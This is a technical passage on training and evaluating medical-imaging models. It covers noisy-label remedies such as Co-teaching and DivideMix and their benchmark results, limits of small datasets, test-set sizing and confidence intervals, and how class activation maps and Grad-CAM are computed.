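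A badly estimated matrix of label-error rates can make a model much less accurate than ordinary training would. In *Co-teaching* (2018), Han, Yao and colleagues changed 45% of the labels for each handwritten digit to one particular wrong digit. Ordinary training got 56.5% of test digits right, and a method using an estimated matrix got 0.24%. Random guessing would get 10%, so the estimated matrix had presumably swapped the right and wrong digits.

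Robust losses limit the influence of any single label without modeling its error. Suppose an X-ray is labeled positive, but the model gives that label a probability p of only 0.01. With cross-entropy, the ordinary loss, the gradient on the model's raw output has magnitude 1 − p, or 0.99. If the loss is simply 1 − p, the magnitude is p(1 − p), or about 0.01, so a label with a very low predicted probability has little effect on training. A correct label on a difficult image also has little effect, which slows learning. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) therefore adds a bounded term to the ordinary loss. A related method, CDR, leaves the loss unchanged and restrains the weights that seem to matter only for fitting wrong labels.

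Liu and colleagues use the early phase of training more directly. Their method adds a term to the loss for each image:

λ ln(1 − p·t)

Here *p* lists the model's current class probabilities for an image, *t* is a similar list built from its earlier outputs for the same image, and p·t is the sum of their products. The term falls as the two lists become more similar. Early outputs usually favor the true class, so for a mislabeled image the term counteracts the wrong label's effect on training and can cancel it. For a correctly labeled image, it maintains an influence on training that would otherwise fade. The constant λ sets the term's strength.

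Zhang and colleagues also weaken doubtful labels, by deriving soft targets from radiologists' wording. Their model had the highest AUROC for 13 of 14 findings when compared with nine other methods, by margins of 0.0005 to 0.021. The test labels came from the same kind of report as the training labels, so these gains may not mean better detection of disease.

On PathMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise, SCE raised the best-epoch score from 76.6% to 90.4%. The score fell to 56.2% by the last epochs, so SCE delayed memorization of the wrong labels but did not prevent it.

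### Selecting images by their loss

Other methods try to identify the wrong labels from each image's loss early in training. Networks tend to learn correct labels first, so at that stage correctly labeled images tend to have a small loss and mislabeled images a large one. *ChronoSelect* (2025) notes that many noise-robust methods rely on this assumption.

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced, uses it as follows.

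1. Create two networks with the same design and different random starting weights.
2. For each batch of images, compute every image's loss in both networks.
3. In each network, select the share R of the batch that has the smallest losses.
4. Update each network using only the images that the other one selected.
5. After each epoch, lower R until it reaches the share of labels thought to be correct.

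The fraction of each batch used for training is R = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1), where T is the epoch and τ the noise rate. With half the labels wrong, the program uses nearly all images at first and half of each batch from the tenth epoch on. It can safely use most images early because the networks have not yet memorized any wrong labels. The exchange in step 4 matters because a single network that selected a mislabeled image would fit the wrong label, which would lower the image's loss and lead the network to select it again. Two networks with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

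Co-teaching needs the noise rate, which a hospital rarely knows, and it makes no use of the discarded images. DivideMix, from Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, addresses both points. After a short warm-up on all the data, the program fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses. Each image then has a probability *w* of belonging to the low-loss group. If *w* is below 0.5, the program removes the label but keeps the image, and the average prediction of the two networks takes the label's place. An image with a higher *w* gets a blend of its label and the model's prediction:

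new label = w × recorded label + (1 − w) × prediction

If the recorded label is 1, the model predicts 0.2 and the recorded label has a weight *w* of 0.7, the blended label is 0.76. The method then pushes this value toward 0 or 1 and trains the networks on mixtures of pairs of images. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other's division of the data. DISC, a later method of the same semi-supervised type, sets a separate, changing threshold for each image and relabels some of the images it excludes.

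The table gives accuracy in LNMBench for ordinary training and seven of the methods. The figures are averages over the last five epochs, except in the first column.

| Method | PathMNIST, 50% noise, best epoch | PathMNIST, 50% noise | DermaMNIST, 20% noise | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.6 | 56.5 | 80.0 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| T-Revision | 74.1 | 53.1 | 72.5 | 40.2 | 57.8 | 33.6 |
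| VolMinNet | 77.2 | 54.0 | 71.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| SCE | 90.4 | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 81.7 | 59.1 | 82.0 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| Co-teaching | 91.9 | 86.5 | 73.1 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DISC | 86.8 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |
| DivideMix | 92.3 | 82.4 | 66.7 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |

Selection worked very well on PathMNIST. Co-teaching ended 30 points above ordinary training and kept nearly all the correctly labeled images, but it had the advantage of being given the true noise rate. DISC and DivideMix, which were not given it, let in more wrong labels but still ended above 82%. At 90% noise every method inevitably failed, because with nine classes and errors spread evenly, each wrong class is recorded slightly more often than the right one.

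### Why selection discards rare diseases

The result reverses on DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin photographs in seven classes of very unequal size. With 20% noise, Co-teaching ended at 73.1%, against 80.0% for ordinary training. Co-teaching misclassified every test image in two of the smaller classes.

A program that discards the images with the largest losses can remove correctly labeled images of rare diagnoses. Early in training, a model gives high probabilities to common diagnoses, because they are usually right, and low ones to rare diagnoses. Suppose it gives a rare lesion type a probability of 0.01. A photograph correctly labeled with that type then has a loss of 4.6. If the model gives melanoma a probability of 0.10, a common mole wrongly labeled as melanoma has a loss of only 2.3, so the program discards the correctly labeled photograph first. Because the model never trains on the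 discarded images, it keeps giving the rare type a low probability, and the loss stays high.

Ma and colleagues found this pattern when they checked which images Co-teaching had kept. It kept almost every correctly labeled image of the largest class. In the two classes where it scored zero, the correctly labeled images had larger losses than most mislabeled ones, and Co-teaching dropped every correctly labeled image early on. DISC, which selects images by confidence, did the same in one of these classes.

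DermaMNIST differs from PathMNIST in more than its class sizes, so the researchers also made an unequal version of PathMNIST in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. On the original version with 20% noise, Co-teaching and DISC beat ordinary training in every class. On the unequal version, they still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but did worse on the small classes. Only the number of images had changed, which is good evidence that rarity causes the problem. Overall accuracy can therefore rise even when accuracy on rare diseases falls. CDR, which discards nothing, beat ordinary training in every class of both versions.

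### Results with real label errors

Remedies for label noise often work better on random errors than on realistic ones, as *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) points out. LNMBench confirms this for medical images. DRTiD contains 3,100 photographs of the retina, to be graded for diabetic eye disease on five levels. Community health workers supplied the training labels, and experts agreed on the test labels. Kaggle DR+ uses the same five grades, and the CheXpert task is to recognize one of five chest findings.

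On these three datasets, Co-teaching, DISC and DivideMix all ended below ordinary training. On both retinal datasets, DISC did well only on healthy eyes and had almost zero accuracy on every grade of disease, so the model behind its 45.2% on DRTiD is useless for screening. Only SCE and CDR ended above ordinary training on all three datasets, and SCE's advantage on Kaggle DR+ was just 0.3 points.

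The researchers then adapted the semi-supervised methods. They softened the labels during the warm-up, added the extra term from SCE and gave each class its own selection threshold, so that rare classes no longer competed with common ones. The adapted DISC rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD and had the highest final accuracy on all three datasets. However, its lead over the best unadapted method was at most 1.2 points, and the researchers had designed the changes after seeing the earlier methods fail on the same datasets.

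All these comparisons leave out methods made specifically for medical images, because Ma and colleagues included only methods with public code.

### Choosing when to stop

The simplest protection against memorization is to stop training when test accuracy peaks, but finding the true peak requires correct labels. Ma and colleagues therefore also recorded test accuracy at the epoch that scored highest on a validation set with noisy labels. On PathMNIST with 50% noise, ordinary training had 76.3% test accuracy at that epoch, almost the same as at its best epoch. Details memorized from training images don't help a model classify validation images, so validation accuracy falls once memorization begins, even if many validation labels are wrong.

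The rule changes the comparison on real label errors. Each cell below gives accuracy over the last epochs, then accuracy at the epoch chosen with noisy validation labels.

| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4 / 59.4 | 65.6 / 67.2 | 37.1 / 34.3 |
| SCE | 56.0 / 55.1 | 65.9 / 65.5 | 40.5 / 38.2 |
| CDR | 50.8 / 52.6 | 67.9 / 67.5 | 38.0 / 35.8 |
| Adapted DISC | 57.2 / 58.2 | 68.5 / 68.9 | 40.7 / 41.2 |

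On DRTiD, ordinary training stopped at a sensible point did at least as well as every remedy in the benchmark. Much of SCE's apparent benefit there came from protecting against training for too long. A team that reports a gain from a noise-robust method should compare it with ordinary training stopped this way, since the comparison takes almost no extra effort.

On CheXpert, the rule made ordinary training worse. The best epoch reached 43.1%, but selecting by the noisy validation labels gave one with 34.3%, probably because the training and validation labels, both mined from reports, share systematic errors.

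Noisy validation labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* reports an experiment on everyday photographs in which a Co-teaching model had a true accuracy of 69.9% and another model had 65.8%. On validation labels with 40% instance-dependent noise, the other model appeared slightly better, at 46.5% against 45.9%. When errors at the same rate were spread evenly, the ranking was correct.

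Some stopping rules need no validation labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) proposes a way to measure memorization during training using unlabeled images. The paper also cites evidence that test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, so the first peak in accuracy may not be the highest.

### Relabeling the most doubtful cases

None of these methods adds information about the patient. Relabeling does, but experts can rarely re-read a whole dataset. Active label cleaning, the method in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, uses a model to decide which images they should see first. Its priority score is

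priority = −ln(probability of the recorded label) − entropy of the prediction

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is large when the model's prediction contradicts the label. Entropy is largest when the predicted probability is near 50%, so subtracting it moves ambiguous images down the list. For example, if an X-ray is labeled free of pneumonia but the model gives it a 95% probability of pneumonia, its priority is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. If a second X-ray has the same label but a probability of 60%, its priority is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The first label is probably a mistake that one or two readings will correct, while the second X-ray might need many readers before a majority forms. The Korean study had suggested the opposite order, starting with images that score between 0.4 and 0.6.

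The researchers tested the method on 26,684 NIH X-rays, about 12.7% of which had a wrong label for pneumonia-like opacities. Even when an ordinary network ranked the images, raising the share of correct labels from about 87% to 90% took a third as many new readings as checking images in random order. The new readings were simulated from the confidence that radiologists had recorded earlier, so the reduction could differ in practice.

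Better labels also produced better models, at least on everyday photographs. With 30% of the training labels wrong, ordinary training reached 64.1%, and the early-learning method of Liu and colleagues reached 67.0%. Ordinary training after relabeling reached between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on which model ranked the images. Training with fully correct labels reached 73.6%.

Relabeling is also safer for rare diseases. A correctly labeled rare case has a large loss, so Co-teaching would discard it among the first. Relabeling would place it near the top of the list, where a radiologist looks at the image and confirms the label, which takes a few minutes. The method remains weak against consistent errors. If a model has learned to classify air under the skin as "emphysema", its predictions will match the wrong labels, and those cases will fall to the bottom of the list. The researchers recommend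 cleaning the evaluation labels first, because a team with faulty evaluation labels can't tell whether any remedy has worked.

### Noisy outlines

For models that outline an organ or lesion, label noise means a misplaced boundary. In *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distorted the training outlines of lungs on chest X-rays. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlined regions divided by the sum of their areas, so 100% is a perfect match.

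Outlines distorted to be too small had a Dice score of 61% against the true outlines. A model trained on them with the ordinary loss scored 60%, and one trained with Co-teaching scored 63%, so both had learned the shrunken shape. When some outlines were too large and others too small, the ordinary model scored 76% and Co-teaching 92%. The errors in opposite directions had largely canceled out, as with the dental boxes.

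Small-loss selection has the same weakness here as with rare diseases. Pixels near a boundary are hard to classify even when their labels are right, so their loss is large and the program drops them, although they matter most for the outline. Wang and colleagues propose a method that groups neighboring pixels of similar brightness and uses these groups to correct the labels. With undersized outlines, it scored 93% on lungs and 80% on breast tumors in ultrasound images. Part of its success on lungs is probably due to their visible edge on an X-ray, which many tumors lack.

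## What small datasets do to a model and to its test

Even a dataset with perfect labels can be too small to train a model well or to test it.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's score against the number of training cases. He and McMillan (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Radiomics and Deep Learning Models for Disease Detection*, measured these curves for models that sort chest X-rays into four classes: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and other lung opacity. They trained neural networks on 24 to 4,000 images and tested them on 344 images per class. They also trained simpler classifiers on radiomics features, which are hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture.

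| Training images | Best network, AUROC | Best network, accuracy | Random forest on radiomics features, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.839 | 58.0% | 0.741 |
| 48 | 0.859 | 65.7% | 0.758 |
| 100 | 0.902 | 72.4% | 0.797 |
| 248 | 0.948 | 81.8% | 0.833 |
| 4,000 | 0.996 | 96.0% | 0.885 |

The best network outperformed radiomics even with 24 images, about six per class, although some researchers expect radiomics to cope better with small datasets. But ConvNeXtXLarge, one of the three networks, scored only 0.691 with 24 images, below the random forest. The score of 0.996 with the most images may overstate performance. The images came from several repositories, and if some of these supplied mostly one class, a network could raise its score by recognizing the repository.

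Learning curves often follow a power law:

AUROC(n) = α − β / n^γ

Here α is the plateau the model approaches, β sets how far below it the model starts, and γ sets how fast the gap closes. With α = 0.95, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the AUROC is 0.85 with 25 cases, 0.90 with 100 and 0.925 with 400, so halving the remaining gap takes four times as many cases.

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, fitted this formula to 21 findings in MIMIC-CXR. In their version, *n* counts only the X-rays that show the finding. They varied *n* from 5 to 1,000, added five normal X-rays for each positive one, and repeated every experiment ten times. They conclude that 50 to 100 positive cases are often enough to predict how well a model will eventually perform.

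Single forecasts can still be far off. A curve fitted to results from fewer than 50 cases predicted that one model would reach an AUROC of 0.90 for atelectasis with 67 cases, but it reached only 0.81 with all the available cases. The fit also forced the plateau to lie between 0.8 and 1, yet none of the four models scored above 0.74 for a fractured collarbone. The formula may therefore predict improvements that don't occur for findings like this.

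*Artificial intelligence for ovarian cancer diagnosis via ultrasound*, a systematic review, found almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of images in a study and its reported accuracy, among studies with up to 5,000 images. Within a single study, however, more data does help, so some small studies probably score well for other reasons, such as easier cases, a lucky test set or patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

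### Counting patients instead of images

A brain scan contains many slices, so a collection can hold thousands of images of a disease that only a few dozen of its patients had. BraTS 2020, a public collection of brain MRI scans, covers 369 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor, but only 76 had the less aggressive, low-grade form. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) used slices from this collection to train a model to tell low-grade from high-grade tumors. On 1,032 test slices, the model correctly classified 9% of the low-grade slices, and its overall accuracy was 74.0%, lower than the 79.5% it would have scored by labeling every slice high-grade.

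The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of this failure, but cutting more slices from the same 76 tumors would probably not have helped much. Statisticians have a rough formula for how much repeated measurements are worth. If each patient contributes *m* images and the results for two images of one patient have a correlation of ρ, then *n* images carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

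independent ones. With 1,000 images from 100 patients and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122.

Repeated images of the same patient do more harm when they appear in both the training and test data. Suppose 80% of the test images come from patients who also have images in the training set, and the model gets 98% of these right but only 75% of the images of new patients. Its test accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 75% = 93.4%, but a new patient at the hospital has only a 75% chance of a correct result.

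Such overlaps are hard to rule out in public datasets. Alshamlan split the glioma images by slice and not by patient, which probably made the test too easy, yet the model still failed it. BRISC2025, another brain MRI collection in that study, has no patient identifiers, so it cannot be split by patient. Nechaev and colleagues duplicated normal X-rays when they had too few. They describe this step before the split, and if they also did it in that order, some test images were exact copies of training images.

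### Many models fit the same few patients

Small datasets leave a model underspecified, which means that many different models fit the data equally well. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews research on this problem, which it calls "multiplicity". By its definition, two models are equally good if their scores differ by no more than a set tolerance on every chosen measure, such as accuracy. Two equally good models show multiplicity if they differ by more than a set amount in some other respect that matters, such as their predictions for individual patients or their heat maps (discussed in a later section). Developers choose between such models partly by accident, for instance when they pick a random seed.

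The fewer patients a dataset has, the more likely it is that an irrelevant image feature will match the diagnoses by chance. Suppose a dataset has ten patients, five of them diseased, and 10,000 yes-or-no image features unrelated to the disease. If each feature has a 50% chance of being present in each patient, independently of the others, the chance that it matches all ten labels or their exact reverse is 2 / 2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. On average, about 20 of the 10,000 features will separate the diseased from the healthy perfectly. With 20 patients, the expected number drops to 0.02. These numbers are only an illustration, because real image features are often correlated and can vary by degree.

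Collecting more patients removes coincidences of this kind, but not a shortcut built into how a hospital works. If a clinic photographs suspected cancers with one camera and routine cases with another, the camera's color cast predicts cancer as well among 10,000 patients as among ten. Only external validation at a place without this link would expose the shortcut.

### Seeds, splits and other hospitals

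*Beyond Accuracy* (Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi, 2026) tested six models for detecting glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on four public sets of retinal photographs. It repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and each seed apparently also changed how the images were split into training, validation and test sets.

| Dataset | Images | With glaucoma | Test images | Best AUROC within the dataset |
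|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIM-ONE | 485 | 35% | 97 | 0.989 |
| DRISHTI-GS | 101 | 69% | 21 | 0.827 |
| HYGD | 747 | 73% | 150 | 0.986 |
| ORIGA | 650 | 26% | 131 | 0.786 |

Alhasson and colleagues call the variation between runs "non-negligible" and show it in box plots, but they give no standard deviations. The test set sizes give an idea of how large it could be. DRISHTI-GS has 21 test photographs, so each one changes accuracy by almost five percentage points. Even without retraining, the score of a model that is right 85% of the time would vary across random sets of that size with a standard deviation of about eight points. The operating threshold for this dataset was chosen using nine validation images. HYGD, with 150 test images, is steadier, but the paper describes splits that preserve the share of glaucoma cases and doesn't mention grouping images by patient. Its high score may therefore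 be partly due to the same patients appearing in both the training and test sets.

Changing the dataset affected performance much more than the seed could have. The best model's accuracy averaged 87.0% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 56.9% when they came from different ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.580, and the other five models averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, no better than chance.

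The models failed in several ways. One model trained on RIM-ONE ranked the ORIGA photographs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its accuracy was 32% because its threshold was badly placed. The best model trained on ORIGA and tested on HYGD had an AUROC of 0.38, so all the models in that test tended to score healthy eyes higher than diseased ones. The features they had learned to associate with glaucoma in ORIGA were, if anything, signs of health in HYGD. The two datasets differed in both camera and framing. ORIGA's images center on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, while HYGD's show a wider view. It is unclear from this experiment which difference caused the failure.

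The brain tumor results in *BrainFusionNet* seem far more reassuring. Chidambaram and Venugopal (2026) trained a network on 5,600 MRI slices in four classes and tested it on another 1,600. Across five seeds, accuracy ranged from 99.75% to 99.87%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, so each run made two to four errors.

All five runs used the same training and test images, so this figure measures only the effect of chance during training, not the effect of which patients were chosen. When Chidambaram and Venugopal divided the training images into five parts and tested on each part in turn, the average accuracy was 98.92%, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The error rate was about five times as high as before, though these models also had a fifth fewer images to learn from. Sampling error in the test set alone gives a 95% interval of 99.45% to 99.94% for the main result, which is much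 wider than the spread between seeds. A stable number of errors also doesn't mean that every run misclassified the same patients.

Neither experiment could keep each patient's slices together, because the dataset has no patient identifiers. The authors therefore also ran the network on 800 slices from BraTS 2020, and it classified 98.25% of them correctly without retraining. This is good evidence that it had learned more than the quirks of its training images. But the task was easier, because the BraTS collection contains no healthy people and neither of the other two tumor types, so the network only had to separate slices with a glioma from tumor-free slices of the same patients.

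### Borrowing from larger collections

The most common remedy for scarce data is transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network already trained on another task, usually classifying everyday photographs. They can adjust all its weights, or freeze most of them and train only a small classifier on the features the network produces. Training fewer weights makes the model less likely to overfit the training patients. The best glaucoma model used a frozen network, combining 512 of its features with measures of texture and shape and passing them to a random forest. A network with 134 million weights, fine-tuned on the same images, did worse both within datasets (0.80) and across them (0.47). The two models also differed in other ways, so freezing alone may not explain the gap.

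Foundation models apply the same idea to medical images. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* describes several ways to train them without diagnostic labels. In one, the program hides patches of an image and the network learns to fill them in. In another, the network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to other images. In a third, the network learns to match each image with its text.

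Nechaev and colleagues compared three such models for chest X-rays with ResNet-50, a network pretrained on everyday photographs. They froze all four and trained only a final layer on each. The table shows the AUROC with all available training cases for five of the 21 findings.

| Finding | ResNet-50 | Rad-DINO (images only) | XrayCLIP (images and text) | XraySigLIP (images and text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
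| Aortic dissection | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Lung mass | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Rib fracture | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Atelectasis | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Collarbone fracture | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The gains are large, but most of them came from the two models that learned from text. Rad-DINO, which learned from images alone, scored below ResNet-50 on three findings. A report that mentions a rib fracture is almost a label for it, so the text models had help that Rad-DINO lacked. They may also have had an unfair advantage, because their pretraining data could have included the test patients' X-rays and reports. Nechaev and colleagues say that none of the models trained on the structured labels, but that doesn't rule this out.

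Pretraining on more of the same small dataset is less promising. In the glaucoma benchmark, a network that first learned to remove artificial noise from the images had an AUROC of 0.68 within datasets, compared with 0.80 for the fine-tuned network without this step. The first network seems to have been much smaller, though, which may account for some of the difference.

### Features that identify the hospital

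Features learned from large collections also reflect where an image was made. In pathology, centers differ in staining, scanners and laboratory protocols, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a Robustness Index to measure this effect. For each tissue image, the index takes the 50 images with the most similar features and compares how many share its cancer type with how many share its medical center. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above one, which means that cancer type influenced its features more strongly than medical center did.

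*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that in an evaluation of ten models, a classifier could identify the medical center from the features of nine of them with 93% to 99% accuracy. It also summarizes a later evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models with more pretraining data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Standardizing the stain colors and correcting the features for center effects did not eliminate the drop in performance between centers.

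A model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information for a diagnosis. The risk that it will be used is greatest when labels are few. If a team has 30 labeled cancers and 25 of them come from one center, a small classifier can score well by detecting that center from the hospital information already in a foundation model's features. Foundation models therefore reduce the number of labels a team needs, but those labels should still come from just as many hospitals.

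### Augmented and synthetic images

Augmentation creates more training images by flipping, rotating, brightening or blending existing ones. In the brain tumor study, accuracy fell from 99.81% to 98.94% without Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The model trained with Mixup classified 14 more test images correctly.

Augmentation creates label noise when it doesn't preserve the diagnosis. Nechaev and colleagues trained on random square crops that covered 3% to 33% of the X-ray. If a crop from an X-ray with a fracture leaves out the broken rib, its positive label is wrong. This may have lowered the scores for small, local findings such as fractures.

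Augmentation can teach a model to ignore brightness or position, but it adds no patients. Synthetic images from a generator have a similar limit. A generator trained on 30 patients with a rare disease can recombine features of their scans, but it has no information about forms of the disease that none of them had. If the generator closely reproduces some of its training patients' scans, the synthetic images must also stay on the same side of the train-test split as the patients they are based on.

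### How many patients a test needs

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with a different sample of test patients. For a proportion such as sensitivity, the Wilson interval works well even with small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured proportion, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a model finds 45 of 50 diseased cases, its sensitivity is 90% and the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about one in 25 to one in five. If it finds nine of ten, its sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval widens to about 60% to 98%.

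To plan a test, a team can turn a simpler version of the formula around. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of plus or minus five points,

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

diseased cases. If 5% of patients have the disease, the team has to collect about 139 / 0.05, or roughly 2,800, unselected patients, and each one needs a reliable diagnosis. Halving the margin takes four times as many. Gathering 139 known cases directly is cheaper and still gives a sensitivity, but known cases may be more obvious than those in daily practice, and the artificial mix says nothing direct about precision.

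Adding healthy patients does little to make the AUROC estimate more precise either. For a model with a true AUROC of 0.85, a standard formula from Hanley and McNeil gives a standard error of 0.039 when the test has 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients. Increasing the number of healthy patients to 5,000 only reduces the standard error to 0.034. With 200 of each, it falls to 0.019, even though the test has less than a tenth as many patients as the one with 5,000 healthy patients.

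Many test sets are smaller than this. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, cite a median test set size of 62 cases among segmentation papers at a major 2023 conference. They also used simulated samples based on 24 imaging tasks to check whether common types of confidence interval contain the true value as often as they should. Depending on the task and the measure, intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases to be reliable. Averages that give every class equal weight needed more, presumably because a rare class counts as much as a common one.

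These intervals apply to a single trained model and don't include the variation that would come from retraining it with another seed or on other patients. Estimating the full uncertainty therefore requires repeated training as well as a large test set.

### When labels are both few and wrong

Wrong labels make a small dataset smaller still. Suppose half the patients are diseased, and some image feature is higher in them by an average of *d*. If a share *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, the group labeled diseased is a mixture, and so is the group labeled healthy. The average difference between the two groups shrinks to (1 − 2e)d, while the scatter within each group stays about the same. Random error falls with the square root of the number of patients, so detecting the smaller difference equally well takes

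1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many. With 20% errors, 1 − 2e is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. A thousand such labels are therefore worth about 360 correct ones.

As with test labels, the loss is greater for rare diseases. If a share π of patients is diseased and a share *q* carries a positive label, the value of each label becomes

(1 − 2e)² × π(1 − π) / [q(1 − q)]

This is the squared correlation between the recorded label and the truth.

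| Labels wrong | Value of 1,000 labels, half of patients diseased | Value of 1,000 labels, 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 810 | 450 |
| 10% | 640 | 250 |
| 20% | 360 | 100 |
| 30% | 160 | 35 |

These figures are rough and rest on strong assumptions. They assume that label errors occur at random and at the same rate in both classes, that each feature is only weakly related to the disease, and that the model learns the average pattern without memorizing individual labels. The noise-robust methods in the previous section try to ensure the last of these. Assuming equal error rates is pessimistic for a rare disease, since few labelers would call a fifth of healthy patients ill.

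Wrong test labels also increase the number of test patients needed. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, they shrank the measured gap between two models to 78% of its true size, so detecting that gap takes about 1.6 times as many patients (1 / 0.78²).

A team with 1,000 labels, 20% of them wrong, can match the value of 1,000 correct labels by adding about 1,800 patients with labels of the same quality, or by having experts check the labels it already has. Adding patients works only if the errors are random. If the labelers keep missing the same kind of faint case, as the dermatologists did with some melanomas, a model trained on more data learns the same mistakes more precisely.

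## How heat maps are computed and how their stability is measured

Heat maps are meant to expose shortcuts like those that models learn from small datasets. They divide a model's score among the parts of an image, but there is no single correct way to do this. Attribution methods define a part's contribution differently, and most have settings that change the map.

### Class activation maps

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each cell of a channel holds a number, its activation, that indicates how strongly a learned pattern is present there. In the DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues, an X-ray yields 1,024 channels of 10 × 10 cells. The network averages each channel A_k over the grid, multiplies the average by a weight w_k for the finding, and adds a constant *b*, the bias:

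z = b + Σₖ wₖ × average(Aₖ)

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied the same weights before the averaging instead of after it. This gives the class activation map, whose value in the cell at row *u* and column *v* is

M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

A cell has a high value where patterns that count toward the finding are strong. If the grid has H rows and W columns, adding up all its cells gives

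Σ M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ × HW × average(Aₖ) = HW × (z − b)

So the sum of the map is proportional to the score *z* minus its bias. A hypothetical network with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid illustrates this.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (weight 2) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Channel 2 (weight −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Class activation map | 6 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

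The score minus its bias is 2 × 1.25 − 0.5 = 2, and the map's values add up to 8, which is 4 × 2.

As Chapagai and colleagues point out, the map therefore rearranges the score's evidence rather than measuring it independently. A false alarm with a high score must also have strong positive values in its map. The map does add information about location, since values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 would produce the same score as 6, 2, −1 and 1. The identity does not show whether location helps to reveal errors.

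The location is also approximate. Each cell of DenseNet-121's grid corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but its activation depends on a much wider area of the X-ray, so the evidence behind a bright cell may lie outside its square.

### Grad-CAM and its variants

Class activation maps require a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended them to other convolutional networks by replacing the weights with gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one activation changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each channel and uses the results as weights:

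αₖ = (1/HW) Σ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u, v)

map(u, v) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because maps without it sometimes highlighted objects of other classes.

In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient is w_k/HW in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by HW, with negative values set to zero. The resulting map does not show the evidence against a finding and no longer adds up to the score. In the example, the values before the division become 6, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 9 instead of 8.

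Software usually rescales each heat map so that its highest value gets the strongest color. The map then shows the same strongest color whether the model's probability was 0.51 or 0.99, so a doctor cannot compare the colors on two patients' maps.

Grad-CAM leaves the user to choose the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, which combines complex patterns with some information about position. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps distinguish less well between classes. Lerma and Lucas (2022) report in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that programs also differ in whether they take the gradient of the raw output *z* or of the final probability. If each finding has its own probability, this choice only rescales the map. If the class probabilities must sum to 1, it can change the map's shape, because evidence against one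 class then raises the probabilities of the others.

Grad-CAM++ is meant to make small regions more visible. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an example in which three channels detect parts of an object on a grid of 80 cells. The parts cover 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part is barely visible. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

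wₖ = Σ aₖ(u, v) × ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(u, v))

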